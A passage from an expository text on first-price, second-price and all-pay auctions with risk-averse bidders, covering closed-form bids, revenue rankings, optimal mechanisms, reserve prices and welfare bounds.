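This is the risk-neutral equation with G'/G multiplied by 1/(1−r), which is also what happens when G^(1/(1−r)) replaces G. The bid is therefore

b(v) = v − [∫₀ᵛ G(s)^(1/(1−r)) ds] / G(v)^(1/(1−r)).

A shorter derivation gives the same answer. A CRRA bidder chooses the bid that maximises the chance of winning times (gain)^(1−r). Raising this product to the power 1/(1−r) does not change which bid is best, and turns the objective into the gain times (chance of winning)^(1/(1−r)), which is a risk-neutral bidder's objective with a different probability. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) applies this step to contractors who differ in r. The step does not give an explicit formula in that case, but it allows a numerical method designed for risk-neutral bidders to be reused with small changes.

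Since G = F^(n−1), the new exponent on F is (n−1)/(1−r). CRRA bidders thus bid as if they were risk neutral and had (n−1)/(1−r) rivals instead of n−1. At r = 1/2, the number of rivals in effect doubles. With uniform values, the bid is

b(v) = (n−1)v/(n−r).

EconPort's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions* credits this generalisation of the risk-neutral bid to 1982 work by James Cox, Vernon Smith and colleagues. Many papers define r as the exponent rather than as 1 minus the exponent, so they write the same bid as (n−1)v/(n−1+r).

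With two bidders and r = 1/2, this formula gives a bid of 2v/3. The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, so the seller expects 4/9, up from 1/3 under risk neutrality. Three risk-neutral bidders would also bid 2v/3 each, but the seller would then expect 1/2, because the highest of three values averages 3/4. In this example, risk aversion raises bids as much as a third bidder would, but it does not raise the expected highest value.

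### Beyond the two standard families

The shortcut for power utility works for more than power utility. Whenever the formula for some utility function u is known, replacing G by G^(1/(1−r)) gives the formula for u^(1−r), provided a loser's utility is zero. Applied to CARA, it solves the auction for

u(y) = [(1 − e^(−αy))/α]^(1−r),

a concave family that includes both CARA (r = 0) and CRRA (α approaching zero). The bid is the CARA bid computed as if Y had distribution G^(1/(1−r)). For two uniform bidders with α = 1 and r = 1/2, the highest bid is ln 2, or about 0.693. CARA and CRRA are therefore not the only solvable cases, and there may be others.

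For most concave functions, though, no such trick is available. Take logarithmic utility, u(y) = ln(1 + y). Marginal utility is then e^(−z), and with two uniform bidders the equation is

z' = e^(−z) − z/v.

This equation is neither linear nor of Bernoulli type, and no general method solves equations of the form z' = h(z) − (G'/G)z for an arbitrary h. Accordingly, Fibich and Gavious (2008) write in *Asymptotic Analysis of Large Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders* that explicit formulas for bids and revenue are missing "except for some special cases". Their remark describes what is available for a general u and does not prove that every other case is unsolvable.

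EconPort describes a model in which the logarithm of utility is strictly concave in the gain, which allows for risk-averse and some risk-loving bidders. The equilibrium has no closed form, but we can still tell that more risk-averse bidders bid more at the same value and that the slope of the bidding rule always lies between 0 and 1.

*Price of Anarchy for First Price Auction with Risk-Averse Bidders* (Zhuang, Wang and Wang, 2023) bounds the auction's efficiency without using a formula for its equilibrium. It measures welfare as the winner's utility plus the seller's. If both have the same concave utility function u, welfare is greatest when the bidder with the highest value v wins and pays v/2, which gives 2u(v/2). In a symmetric equilibrium, that bidder wins and pays some price b between 0 and v. Because u is concave, u(v − b) + u(b) is at least u(v), which exceeds u(v/2), so the auction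 achieves more than half the maximum welfare.

The bound of one half also holds when values come from different distributions. With a risk-neutral seller, however, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero. This result depends partly on the welfare measure, because multiplying a bidder's utility function by a constant leaves every bid unchanged but changes how much that bidder's utility counts relative to the seller's money.

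### What initial wealth does to the formulas

The CRRA formula leaves out wealth. Suppose instead that each bidder starts with a known wealth w and applies the power function to final wealth. After subtracting the utility of losing, the utility of a gain y is

u(y) = (w + y)^(1−r) − w^(1−r).

At r = 1/2, this gives h(z) = 1/[2(z + √w)]. If w is zero, multiplying the equation by 2z cancels the z in the denominator and leaves a linear equation for z², the gain. If w is positive, the same step leaves the fraction z/(z + √w), so the Bernoulli method no longer works.

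Wealth also changes the bids a great deal. In the example with two uniform bidders, a square-root bidder with value 1 bids 0.667 when wealth w is zero. Solved numerically, the bid is about 0.517 when w = 1 and 0.502 when w = 10, close to the risk-neutral 0.5.

Bids under CARA utility do not depend on wealth. Adding wealth w to every outcome multiplies the utility difference between winning and losing by e^(−αw) for every bid, so the ranking of bids stays the same.

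The table compares the two-bidder uniform auction across utility functions. The last two rows come from numerical solutions, and Fibich and Gavious report the same revenue for logarithmic utility.

| Utility of a gain y | Bid at value 1 | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| CARA, α = 1 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| CARA, α = 5 | 0.677 | 0.426 |
| √y (CRRA, no wealth) | 0.667 | 0.444 |
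| √(1 + y) − 1 (CRRA, wealth of 1) | 0.517 | 0.342 |
| ln(1 + y) | 0.534 | 0.351 |

CARA bidders with α = 5 make a higher top bid than square-root bidders with no wealth, but they bring in less revenue because square-root bidders offer two-thirds of their value even when that value is low.

The direction of the wealth effect can be known even without an explicit bidding formula. Gentry, Li and Lu (2015), in *Existence of Monotone Equilibrium in First Price Auctions with Private Risk Aversion*, study bidders who each have private information about their value, risk aversion and initial wealth. A bidder's three characteristics may be correlated with each other but are independent of other bidders' characteristics, and their distribution may differ from bidder to bidder. Under CRRA, with r below 1, an equilibrium exists in which bids rise with value and risk aversion and fall with wealth. Under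 CARA, an equilibrium exists in which bids rise with value and risk aversion and do not depend on wealth.

Gentry and colleagues' proof does not use the differential equations. They first show that, whatever rivals do, a richer CRRA bidder never has a reason to bid more than an otherwise identical poorer one. They then restrict bids to a finite grid, where known theorems guarantee an equilibrium, and show that the equilibria on finer and finer grids lead to one in the original auction.

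The earlier choice between bidding 0.40 and 0.50 with a value of 0.8 illustrates the first step. A square-root bidder with no wealth prefers the higher bid if it raises the chance of winning by more than 15%. The threshold rises to 31% with wealth of 1, close to the 33% for a risk-neutral bidder. Wealth makes the bidder less afraid of losing the auction and so more willing to risk losing in order to pay less.

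The proof requires wealth to vary, and Gentry and colleagues say more work is needed for CRRA bidders who all have zero wealth but differ privately in risk aversion, which is the case the early CRRA models assumed. In that case, marginal utility is unbounded at zero.

### An experiment with random changes in wealth

Testing for a wealth effect in the laboratory is difficult because students who bid low tend to make more profit when they win, so a link between high earnings and low bids could reflect differences between students instead of an effect of money. Ham, Kagel and Lehrer (2001) addressed this in *Randomization, Endogeneity and Laboratory Experiments* by adding a lottery after each auction. Every student won $1 or lost 50 cents with equal chance, regardless of how they had bid.

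Ninety-six students at the University of Pittsburgh each bid in thirty first-price auctions, in groups of four or six. They started with $7 and knew their own values, which were positively correlated with their rivals' values. Each extra dollar in a student's balance lowered their bid by about 3 cents. The estimate was 3.4 cents when Ham and colleagues used only the lottery winnings to isolate changes in the balance due to chance. In groups of four, students bid an average of $2.36 below their value, and the balance effect accounted for 60 cents of this.

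The direction of the effect fits CRRA and conflicts with CARA. Its size is hard to explain with either, at least if wealth includes a person's savings. Ham and colleagues think it implausible that risk preferences would respond to such small sums. They suggest that students arrived with an earnings target, bid high at first to make sure of winning something, and took more chances as they approached the target. They call this explanation largely conjecture. A power utility function applied only to money earned in the session would predict the same direction, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

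### The price of a convenient utility function

*Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) attributes the popularity of CRRA in auction research to its computational ease. With CRRA utility (gain)^(1−r), multiplying all values by ten also multiplies all bids by ten. Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008), in *A pure variation of risk in first-price auctions*, note that only power utility has this property. They cite an earlier experiment that supports it, in which higher cash stakes had no significant effect on how far average bids departed from the risk-neutral prediction. Adding a fixed wealth w to the gain removes both this property and the explicit bidding formula.

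Choosing a utility function for convenience can also determine what a model predicts when the setting changes. Kirchkamp and colleagues consider two bidders with uniform values who each use one bidding rule in several auctions and care about their total income. They derive a closed form for CRRA bidders in one or two auctions and approximate the solution numerically for more. If an integral counts as an explicit formula, however, one exists for any number of auctions. A bidder who wins K auctions earns K(v − b), so expected utility is E[K^(1−r)]·(v − b)^(1−r). Because (v − b)^(1−r) still factors out, the earlier derivation works with E[K^(1−r)] in place of G. At r = 1/2, the top bid falls from 0.667 with one auction to about 0.592 with two, and it approaches the risk-neutral 0.5 as the number of auctions grows.

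With CARA utility, by contrast, a bidder's best bid in each auction is the same whether they enter one auction or fifty, because exponential utility lets them evaluate independent gambles one at a time. A researcher who chose CARA for its explicit bidding formula would therefore conclude that spreading income over many auctions has no effect on bids.

How much the choice of utility function matters also depends on the number of bidders. Fibich and Gavious calculated revenue for three functions with an absolute risk aversion of 1 at zero gain: y − y²/2, ln(1 + y) and CARA with α = 1. With two bidders whose values were uniformly distributed, revenue exceeded the risk-neutral level by 7.7%, 5.3% and 6.2%, respectively. With six bidders, all three differences were close to 1%. The winner gains less when there are more bidders, and the three functions are nearly the same over small gains.

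Square-root utility without wealth, by contrast, raises revenue by 33% with two bidders and still by 9% with six. Its absolute risk aversion, 1/(2y), grows without limit as the gain y shrinks, so bidders are more risk averse in auctions where little is at stake. Any estimate of the effect of risk aversion in a competitive auction that uses the CRRA formula depends on this feature.

The drawback of CARA is that it makes bidders indifferent between auction formats. Matthews shows that bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion prefer the second-price auction to the first-price auction. For example, with square-root utility and two uniform bidders, a bidder with value 1 gets a sure gain of 0.33 in the first-price auction and an uncertain gain in the second-price auction that they value as much as a sure 0.44.

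This matters when sellers compete for bidders. In *Competing first-price and second-price auctions* (Delnoij and De Jaegher, 2018), several sellers each choose one of the two formats, and bidders then choose an auction to enter before learning their values. If bidders have CARA utility, they enter every auction with equal probability, and each seller does best with a first-price auction whatever the other sellers do. If bidders have decreasing absolute risk aversion, they are more likely to enter second-price auctions, and sellers may then offer that format in equilibrium, for instance when the distribution of values is sufficiently skewed.

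## Why revenue equivalence and the standard method of auction design fail

Under risk neutrality, an economist can compare the revenue from two auctions without working out the bids in either, because a short argument, the envelope condition, ties each bidder's payoff to their chance of winning. Repeating this argument with a concave utility function shows which steps fail.

### The envelope condition under risk neutrality

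A bidder with value v who bids as if their value were t wins with probability G(t) and pays m(t) on average, so their expected payoff is vG(t) − m(t). In equilibrium, the best choice is t = v, which gives a payoff of V(v) = vG(v) − m(v).

A bidder whose value is higher by a small amount d can copy the bid of a bidder with value v. The copier wins just as often, pays the same and gets an extra d from each win, so V(v + d) is at least V(v) + d·G(v). Copying in the other direction shows that V(v) is at least V(v + d) − d·G(v + d). As d shrinks, the two bounds meet, which gives

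V'(v) = G(v).

A bidder's payoff is therefore V(0) plus the integral of G from 0 to v, and their average payment is vG(v) minus that payoff. Neither expression contains the bidding rule, so two auctions with the same G and the same V(0) must yield the same payoffs and revenue.

Myerson's method for designing auctions uses the same condition. Suppose the seller slightly raises the chance of winning for bidders with values near v. Each of them will pay v for every extra unit of probability. But every bidder with a higher value now has a better bid to copy, so the seller must leave all of them a larger payoff. There are f(v) bidders near v, where f is the density of values, and 1 − F(v) bidders above them. The net gain per bidder near v is the virtual value,

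v − [1 − F(v)]/f(v).

If a bidder with the lowest value earns nothing, expected revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner. The seller can therefore maximize revenue by selling, for each set of values, to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive. For uniform values on [0,1], the virtual value is 2v − 1, so the seller should set a minimum price of 1/2.

### The envelope condition under risk aversion

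In a first-price auction with risk-averse bidders, V(v) is the expected utility G(v)·u(v − b(v)). The copying argument still works, but a winner now values an extra unit of money at the marginal utility u', so

V'(v) = G(v)·u'(v − b(v)).

In a first-price auction, the condition is V'(v) = G(v)·u'(v − b(v)), and its right-hand side contains the unknown bid b(v). In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival value Y, so the condition is V'(v) = G(v)·E[u'(v − Y) | Y ≤ v]. The bidder with the highest value wins in both formats, but a bidder's expected utility V generally grows with v at a different rate in each.

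With two uniform bidders and square-root utility, V' is about 0.87√v in the first-price auction and √v in the second-price auction.

Even if the payoffs were known, they would not determine revenue. A risk-averse bidder can be equally happy with a certain payment and with an uncertain one that is lower on average, and the seller is not indifferent between the two. CARA utility separates this problem from the first one. Since u' = 1 − αu, the envelope condition for any auction in which losers pay nothing becomes

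V'(v) = G(v) − αV(v).

The prices have dropped out, so the allocation again determines every bidder's expected utility. Revenue still differs, because CARA bidders pay more on average in the first-price auction.

Virtual values fail for similar reasons. The surplus the seller must leave to bidders with values above v now depends on the prices they pay and on their marginal utility at those prices. A single number for each v therefore cannot measure the revenue from selling to a bidder with value v, and the seller can no longer choose the best allocation separately for each set of bidders' values.

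### Which format bidders prefer

The CARA equation explains Matthews's finding that CARA bidders are indifferent between first-price and second-price auctions. A similar comparison explains why bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion prefer the second-price auction.

Suppose a bidder with value v and decreasing absolute risk aversion had the same expected utility in the first-price and second-price auctions. The uncertain gain from winning the second-price auction would then have the higher expected marginal utility, as in Esö and White's argument about risky objects. Expected utility would therefore rise faster with v in that auction, so every bidder above the common starting point does better there.

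Hu, Matthews and Zou (2010) note in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First and Second-Price Auctions* that the ranking reverses under increasing absolute risk aversion. For example, suppose two bidders have quadratic utility, u(y) = y − y²/2, and uniformly distributed values. A numerical solution shows that a bidder with value 1 gets a sure gain of about 0.45 in the first-price auction, while the second-price auction is worth only as much to them as a sure 0.42.

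### Why the first-price auction earns more

Maskin and Riley prove that with risk-averse buyers, a first-price auction earns the seller more than a second-price auction with the same minimum price. This ranking does not depend on how risk aversion changes with wealth.

Let B(v) be the average price that a winner with value v pays in the second-price auction. This is the average of the highest rival value given that it lies below v, or the minimum price if that is higher. Differentiating B and setting the result beside the equation for the first-price bid gives

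B'(v) = [G'(v)/G(v)]·[v − B(v)],

b'(v) = [G'(v)/G(v)]·[u(v − b(v))/u'(v − b(v))].

If u is strictly concave and u(0) = 0, then u(y)/u'(y) is greater than y for every gain y > 0. So if the risk-averse bid b and the risk-neutral bid B were equal at some value, b would be rising faster. Since both start at the minimum price, b is above B at every higher value.

Maskin and Riley extend the proof to their other types of preference, replacing v with the most that a buyer would pay. They also conclude that a risk-averse seller has two reasons to choose the first-price auction. For each value of the winner, its price is certain, and it is higher than the average of the uncertain price in a second-price auction.

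### Why full insurance earns no more than a second-price auction

Risk-averse bidders would pay to avoid the risk of losing, which suggests that the seller could earn even more by insuring them. Suppose the bidder with the highest value wins, but the seller sets payments so that a bidder with value v gets the same net gain S(v) whether they win or lose. A winner pays v − S(v), and a loser receives S(v) in cash.

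A bidder with value v who acts as if their value were t gets S(t) after losing and S(t) + v − t after winning. At t = v the two outcomes coincide, so they have the same marginal utility, and it cancels from the condition for the best choice. What remains is

S'(v) = G(v),

exactly as under risk neutrality. Payments do not depend on u, and revenue equals that of the second-price auction.

The table shows what happens to a bidder with value 0.8 when there are two uniform bidders with square-root utility.

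| Auction | Payment after winning | Payment after losing | Average payment | Certainty equivalent | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.53 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Second-price | 0.40 on average | 0 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Full insurance | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The insured auction is worth nearly twice as much to this bidder as the first-price auction, but the seller gets none of the benefit. In the first-price auction, a bidder who shades their bid risks ending up with nothing, and fear of this keeps bids high. An insured bidder who slightly understates their value faces only a small gamble on top of a guaranteed gain. Bidders with smooth expected utility are nearly risk neutral over small gambles, so the seller has to offer this bidder the same reward for honesty as a risk-neutral one.

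This result applies to Case 1, in which the item has a definite money value. Maskin and Riley show that full insurance is optimal if having the item instead adds to a buyer's utility without changing the marginal utility of money. Risk then does not help separate eager buyers from reluctant ones.

### The optimal auction

To find the best auction for risk-averse bidders, Maskin and Riley let the seller choose three things for each value v: the chance of winning Q(v), the payment b(v) after winning, and the payment a(v) after losing, which may be negative. The seller maximises the average of Qb + (1 − Q)a. In Case 1, there are three constraints:

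- Expected utility must satisfy the envelope condition V'(v) = Q(v)·u'(v − b(v)), or bidders will misstate their values.
- Bidders with the lowest value must be willing to take part, so V(0) cannot be negative.
- For any cutoff y, bidders with values above y cannot win more often than at least one such bidder is present.

Finding the best auction is a control problem, in which one chooses whole functions to maximise a total while a differential equation governs how some quantity changes. Standard methods give conditions that the solution must meet, but rarely a formula. The envelope constraint is not convex, so functions that meet these conditions may still not be optimal. The analysis also requires that the density of values not fall too steeply, which holds for a uniform distribution. When it does fall too steeply, the best auction may give some eager buyers a lower chance of winning than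 less eager ones.

By the envelope condition, bidders' utility grows more slowly with v if winners have a low marginal utility of money. The seller can therefore benefit from exposing bidders to risk, leaving winners better off and losers worse off. This makes a low bid less attractive to someone with a high value, so the seller can charge eager bidders more. Bidders who carry the risk will pay less on average. Starting from full insurance, however, this loss is negligible for a small risk, because the risk premium is proportional to the square of the risk's size, while the reduction in what the seller must concede to bidders with higher values is proportional to the size itself. The seller therefore gains by imposing some risk on every bidder with a chance of winning, except those with the highest possible value. The seller insures them fully because there are no bidders with higher values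 to deter from bidding low.

Under these conditions, the chance of winning, the price after winning and the average payment all rise with eagerness. In Case 1, losers who bid low pay a penalty, which the seller can collect through a non-refundable entry fee, while losers who bid very high receive a subsidy. If absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth, a bidder never pays less after winning than after losing, and the seller turns away bidders with the lowest values. Ordinary auctions instead put the most risk on eager bidders, because they have the most to lose.

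According to *Optimal Auctions: Non-Expected Utility and Constant Risk Aversion* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2021), Matthews found in 1983 that the optimal auction for bidders with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) resembles a first-price auction, except that bidders with low values pay an entry fee and bidders with high values buy partial insurance.

Maskin and Riley also prove that the seller gains nothing from making payments random, as long as risk aversion does not increase too fast with eagerness. If it does, random payments can raise revenue. In their example, a single buyer either is risk neutral with value 1 or has value 3 and utility ln(1 + y) from a gain of y. The seller offers the item either for a sure price of 3 or for a random payment of 4 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The risk-neutral buyer accepts the random payment, which is 1 on average. The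 risk-averse buyer pays the sure price of 3, because having to pay 4 would give them a utility of minus infinity. The seller therefore collects the buyer's full value on average, whichever type the buyer is.

Finding the exact optimum for a given distribution usually requires a computer. *Strategy-proof Selling* (2024) notes that the optimisation has the same form as under risk neutrality, but with nonlinear constraints. For a risk-neutral seller who knows the buyers' utility functions, *Mechanism Design and Risk Aversion* (2011) develops a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. A seller who does not know these functions cannot use the optimum, so simpler choices such as a minimum price are more relevant in practice.

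### Reserve prices

A reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept, lets the seller collect more from the bidders who remain but risks leaving the item unsold. When the seller and bidders are all risk neutral, the best reserve is the same in first-price and second-price auctions. Hu and colleagues prove that it is lower in the first-price auction if the seller, the bidders or both are risk averse.

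Raising the reserve ρ loses the same sales in both formats. In a second-price auction, the benefit comes when exactly one bidder has a value above ρ, and bidders' risk aversion does not affect it. In a first-price auction, the benefit comes from higher bids at every value above ρ. When the reserve rises by a small amount, a risk-neutral bidder with value v raises their bid by G(ρ)/G(v) times that amount. A risk-averse bidder raises it by less. The higher reserve reduces the winner's gain, and u/u' falls more than one-for-one with that gain, so the increase in bids fades faster as v rises.

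With square-root utility and two uniform bidders, the first-price bid is

b(v) = 2v/3 + ρ³/(3v²).

If the seller has no use for the item, expected revenue in the first-price auction is greatest at a reserve price of ρ = 1/e, or about 0.37, compared with 0.5 in the second-price auction. With these reserves, the seller earns 0.456 on average in the first-price auction and 0.417 in the second-price auction, and the chance of no sale is about 14% rather than 25%. Bidders with values between 0.37 and 0.5 can buy only in the first-price auction, so they prefer it, even though bidders with square-root utility would otherwise favour the second-price auction.

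Hu and colleagues show that a more risk-averse seller chooses a lower reserve in either format, to avoid being left with the item. The seller also chooses a lower reserve in the first-price auction when bidders are more risk-averse, if f/F falls as v rises and at least one of the two groups of bidders being compared has non-increasing absolute risk aversion. The same holds if the more risk-averse group's lowest absolute risk aversion exceeds the other group's highest.

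They also prove that the best reserve exceeds the seller's own value for the item as long as absolute risk aversion stays finite. Under CRRA utility applied to the gain alone, absolute risk aversion grows without limit as the gain approaches zero. In the two-bidder example, the best reserve falls to zero once r reaches 2/3. A researcher who used the CRRA formula could therefore conclude that a seller should set no reserve, even though that conclusion depends on extreme risk aversion over tiny gains.

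### Bidders who dislike risk but value money linearly

Concave utility is only one way to represent a dislike of risk. In Menahem Yaari's dual utility theory, money has constant marginal value and people underweight the chance of good outcomes. A gamble that pays 1 with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth g(p), where g is convex with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. With g(p) = p², a fair coin flip that pays 100 for heads and nothing for tails is worth 25, however rich the person is.

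Gershkov and colleagues argue that dual utility suits auctions in which the stakes are small relative to bidders' wealth. Smooth expected utility implies that such bidders are almost risk neutral. Under dual utility, the risk premium shrinks only in proportion to the gamble, so it matters even for small stakes. Their model covers a wider class of preferences with this property, including some forms of loss aversion.

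In a first-price auction, a dual-utility bidder who bids as if their value were t gets g(G(t))·(v − b(t)). This is a risk-neutral bidder's objective with g(G) in place of G, and the solution follows at once:

b(v) = v − [∫ρᵛ g(G(s)) ds]/g(G(v)).

Li, Lu and O'Keefe (2025) derive this formula in *Dual Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First- and Second-Price Auctions* and use it to obtain an explicit equation for the best reserve price. With g(p) = p², bids match those of bidders with square-root utility and no wealth, so the best reserve in the two-bidder example is again 1/e. Their general findings about reserves are close to those of Hu and colleagues, which suggests that the direction of the effect does not depend on why bidders dislike risk.

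The envelope condition for this auction is V'(v) = g(G(v)), which contains no unknown bid. The second-price auction has the same condition, so bidders are indifferent between the two formats. But the allocation does not determine payoffs in every auction. Consider a fully insured bidder with chance of winning Q. Understating their value by a small amount d gives them a chance Q of gaining d, which they value at g(Q)·d. Overstating it by d gives them a chance Q of losing d, which they treat as a sure loss of [1 − g(1 − Q)]·d. To prevent both, the seller can let the insured gain S(v) rise at any rate in the range

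g(Q(v)) ≤ S'(v) ≤ 1 − g(1 − Q(v)).

Gershkov and colleagues use this range to replace exact revenue equivalence with upper and lower bounds on revenue. When bidders are risk-neutral, g(Q) = Q and the bounds coincide.

Full insurance now benefits the seller. An insured bidder dislikes even the small gamble of understating their value, so the seller can let S grow at the slower rate g(Q). In the two-bidder uniform example with g(p) = p², selling to the highest bidder with full insurance earns 1/2, while a first-price auction earns 4/9 and a second-price auction earns 1/3. Gershkov and colleagues prove that for any auction with such bidders, some fully insured auction with the same allocation earns at least as much.

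Much of Myerson's method then works again. The revenue from a bidder with value v is at most

vQ(v) − g(Q(v))·[1 − F(v)]/f(v).

With one buyer, the seller can choose Q separately for each v to maximise this expression, as long as Q does not fall with v. Because g is convex, the best Q may lie between zero and one. If the buyer's value is uniform and g(p) = p², the solution is Q = v/(2(1 − v)) up to v = 2/3, and above that the buyer is certain to get the item. A buyer with value 0.5 gets the item half the time and receives compensation otherwise, while buyers with values above 2/3 pay about 0.55. Expected revenue is about 0.275, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price.

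With several bidders, the seller can't make the choice for each value separately, because there is a limit on how often the bidders can all win. The seller therefore faces a control problem again. Gershkov and colleagues solve it under a condition that generalises Myerson's requirement that virtual values rise with v. As with a single buyer, bidders with intermediate values may face a random allocation.

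### Revenue guarantees without the optimal auction

An auction whose rules don't depend on bidders' risk attitudes may still earn a reasonable share of the best possible revenue. In *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents*, Fu, Hartline and Hoy (2018) study bidders whose utility from a gain y is min(y, C), so gains beyond the cap C add nothing. They prove that the first-price auction earns at least one-fifth of the optimal revenue. The theorem assumes at least two bidders with the same cap and independent values from one distribution with rising virtual values, and it considers only auctions in which losers neither pay nor receive anything.

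The proof bounds the optimal auction's revenue without solving for the auction itself. It first replaces any auction with one that earns at least as much, in which each winner pays either v or v − C. It then bounds the new auction's revenue by the sum of three terms. Two of the terms are each at most the best revenue obtainable from risk-neutral bidders. The third is at most the revenue of a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or their own bid minus C, whichever is higher. A theorem by Bulow and Klemperer implies that with two or more risk-neutral bidders, an ordinary second-price auction earns at least half the risk-neutral optimum. The first-price auction earns at least as much as either second-price auction, so the optimal revenue with risk-averse bidders is at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 times the first-price revenue.

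An auction designed for risk-neutral buyers can do far worse. Suppose a single buyer has C = 1 and a value between 1 and 1,000, and accepts any fixed price p in that range with probability 1/p. Every such price earns 1 on average, and no selling method could earn more from a risk-neutral buyer. But a capped buyer is willing to report their value honestly and pay 1 less than it, because a gain above 1 is worth nothing extra to them. The seller then earns about 6.9 on average, and the advantage grows without limit as the highest possible value rises.

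The factor of five is a worst-case bound, and it leaves out the penalties and subsidies for losers that Maskin and Riley found optimal. Fu and colleagues expect the first-price auction to perform well for other kinds of risk aversion too, but they prove it only for capped utility.

### Welfare guarantees for first-price and all-pay auctions

A related approach bounds the price of anarchy, the ratio of the highest possible welfare to welfare in the worst equilibrium. Kesselheim and Kodric (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents*, define welfare as the bidders' total utility plus the seller's revenue. They scale each bidder's utility so that getting the item free gives utility v and paying v for it gives zero. Bidders may differ in their utility functions and value distributions.

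Earlier work had shown that in a first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders, whatever the bids are, each bidder has an alternative strategy with the following property. If bidders switched to their alternatives one at a time, the payoffs from switching would add up to at least 1 − 1/e of the highest possible welfare, minus the seller's revenue. In equilibrium no bidder gains by switching, so their actual payoffs add up to at least that much. Welfare is the sum of payoffs and revenue, so equilibrium welfare is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible.

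Risk aversion halves the welfare guarantee. Under the alternative strategies, bidders never bid above their values, so they never make a loss. For payments between 0 and v, the scaled concave utility is at least v minus the payment, so the alternatives remain at least as attractive as under risk neutrality. But the highest possible welfare can double, because a bidder may now get utility of nearly v from a purchase while paying the seller nearly v. Kesselheim and Kodric therefore guarantee (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the optimum in every equilibrium of the first-price auction.

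All-pay auctions guarantee at least half of the optimal welfare in equilibrium when bidders are risk-neutral, but guarantee no fixed fraction when bidders are risk-averse, because any positive bid can end in a loss. Kesselheim and Kodric construct an example with three bidders. Two usually have values between 1/2 and 1, but occasionally have values as high as a large number M and then bid high. The third always has value (1/3)·ln(M/2), but is so averse to losses that even a small chance of paying without winning keeps them out. Expected welfare is therefore at most 4, while the third bidder's value grows without limit as M rises.

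The example is extreme. M must exceed about 325,000 before the third bidder's value reaches 4, and their aversion to losses must grow faster than M². Kesselheim and Kodric note that the price of anarchy stays bounded if there is a limit on how steep the utility functions can be.

The guarantee also depends on how one models risk aversion. If bidders maximise their average payoff minus γ times its standard deviation, with γ between 0 and 1, both first-price and all-pay auctions achieve at least one-sixteenth of the optimum. The second-price auction performs well under concave utility if nobody bids above their value, but under this model it can have arbitrarily poor correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the bids. The model also has the odd implication that bidders may refuse a free lottery ticket even when every prize is positive.

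## All-pay auctions, where losers pay too

In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder can insure against losing by bidding more. In an all-pay auction, a higher bid also makes losing less likely, but it makes any loss larger. A bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.3 gets either 0.5 or −0.3, while a bid of 0.4 gives them either 0.4 or −0.4. Under Pease and Whitmeyer's test, one bid can be safer than another only if its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. Neither bid's range contains the other's, so greater risk aversion could favour either bid.

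### The equilibrium condition

Suppose again that bidders have independent private values and all follow the same increasing rule b(v). A bidder with value v who acts as if their value were t has expected utility

G(t)·u(v − b(t)) + [1 − G(t)]·u(−b(t)).

In equilibrium the slope in t must be zero at t = v, which gives

b'(v) = G'(v)·[u(v − b) − u(−b)] / [G(v)·u'(v − b) + (1 − G(v))·u'(−b)],

where b on the right-hand side stands for b(v). The numerator contains the utility difference between winning and losing. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of money, because the bidder pays any increase in the bid whether they win or lose. A bidder with the lowest possible value is sure to lose and bids zero, which provides the starting point.

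In an all-pay auction, the bid affects the loser's payoff, −b, as well as the winner's, so no single change of variable simplifies the equation for a general u, as one did for the first-price auction. The shortcut for power utility also fails, because raising expected utility to a power simplifies a product but not a sum of two terms. Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006), in *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players*, therefore derived properties of the bids without a formula for them.

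Rewriting the numerator shows which way risk aversion pushes. The difference u(v − b) − u(−b) is v times the average marginal utility over all payoffs between −b and v − b. So

b'(v) = vG'(v) × (average marginal utility between −b and v − b) / (expected marginal utility).

The ratio is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder. A risk-averse bidder values extra money most after a loss. When such a bidder is almost sure to lose, expected marginal utility is close to u'(−b), the highest marginal utility in this range, so the ratio is below 1 and the bid rises more slowly with v than under risk neutrality. When the bidder is almost sure to win, the ratio is above 1 and the bid rises faster.

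### Low bids fall and high bids rise

Fibich and colleagues prove that, for any smooth, strictly concave u, bidders with low enough values bid less than they would under risk neutrality, and bidders with values close to the maximum bid more. Laboratory bids often show the same pattern. The first result follows from the ratio, since both bidding rules start at zero. The second needs a further argument, because bids that are below the risk-neutral level at low values might stay below it at high values. Fibich and colleagues prove it by comparing the all-pay auction with the first-price auction.

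Every risk-averse bidder with a value above the lowest prefers the first-price auction to the all-pay auction. By the envelope condition, expected utility in both formats rises with v at the rate G(v)·u'(v − b(v)). If a bidder were at least as well off in the all-pay auction, winning it would have to leave them with more money than winning the first-price auction, because losers pay only in the all-pay auction. Their marginal utility after winning would then be lower, so expected utility would rise more slowly with v in the all-pay auction. Since bidders with the lowest value get zero in both formats, expected utility must be lower in the all-pay auction at every higher value.

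Esö and White had already proved this ranking for bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion, even if their values are related. Fibich and colleagues require independent values but allow any kind of risk aversion.

The bidder with the highest possible value is certain to win in either format, so they can be worse off in the all-pay auction only if they bid more there. Risk aversion raises their first-price bid above the risk-neutral bid, which is the same in both formats for this bidder. Their all-pay bid under risk aversion is therefore higher than both of these bids. Bidders with low values still bid less in the all-pay auction than in the first-price auction.

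### Bids and revenue under weak risk aversion

Bids have a simple approximation when bidders are only slightly risk averse. Let u(y) = y − εy², where ε is small. Marginal utility is 1 − 2εy, so the two quantities in the ratio are

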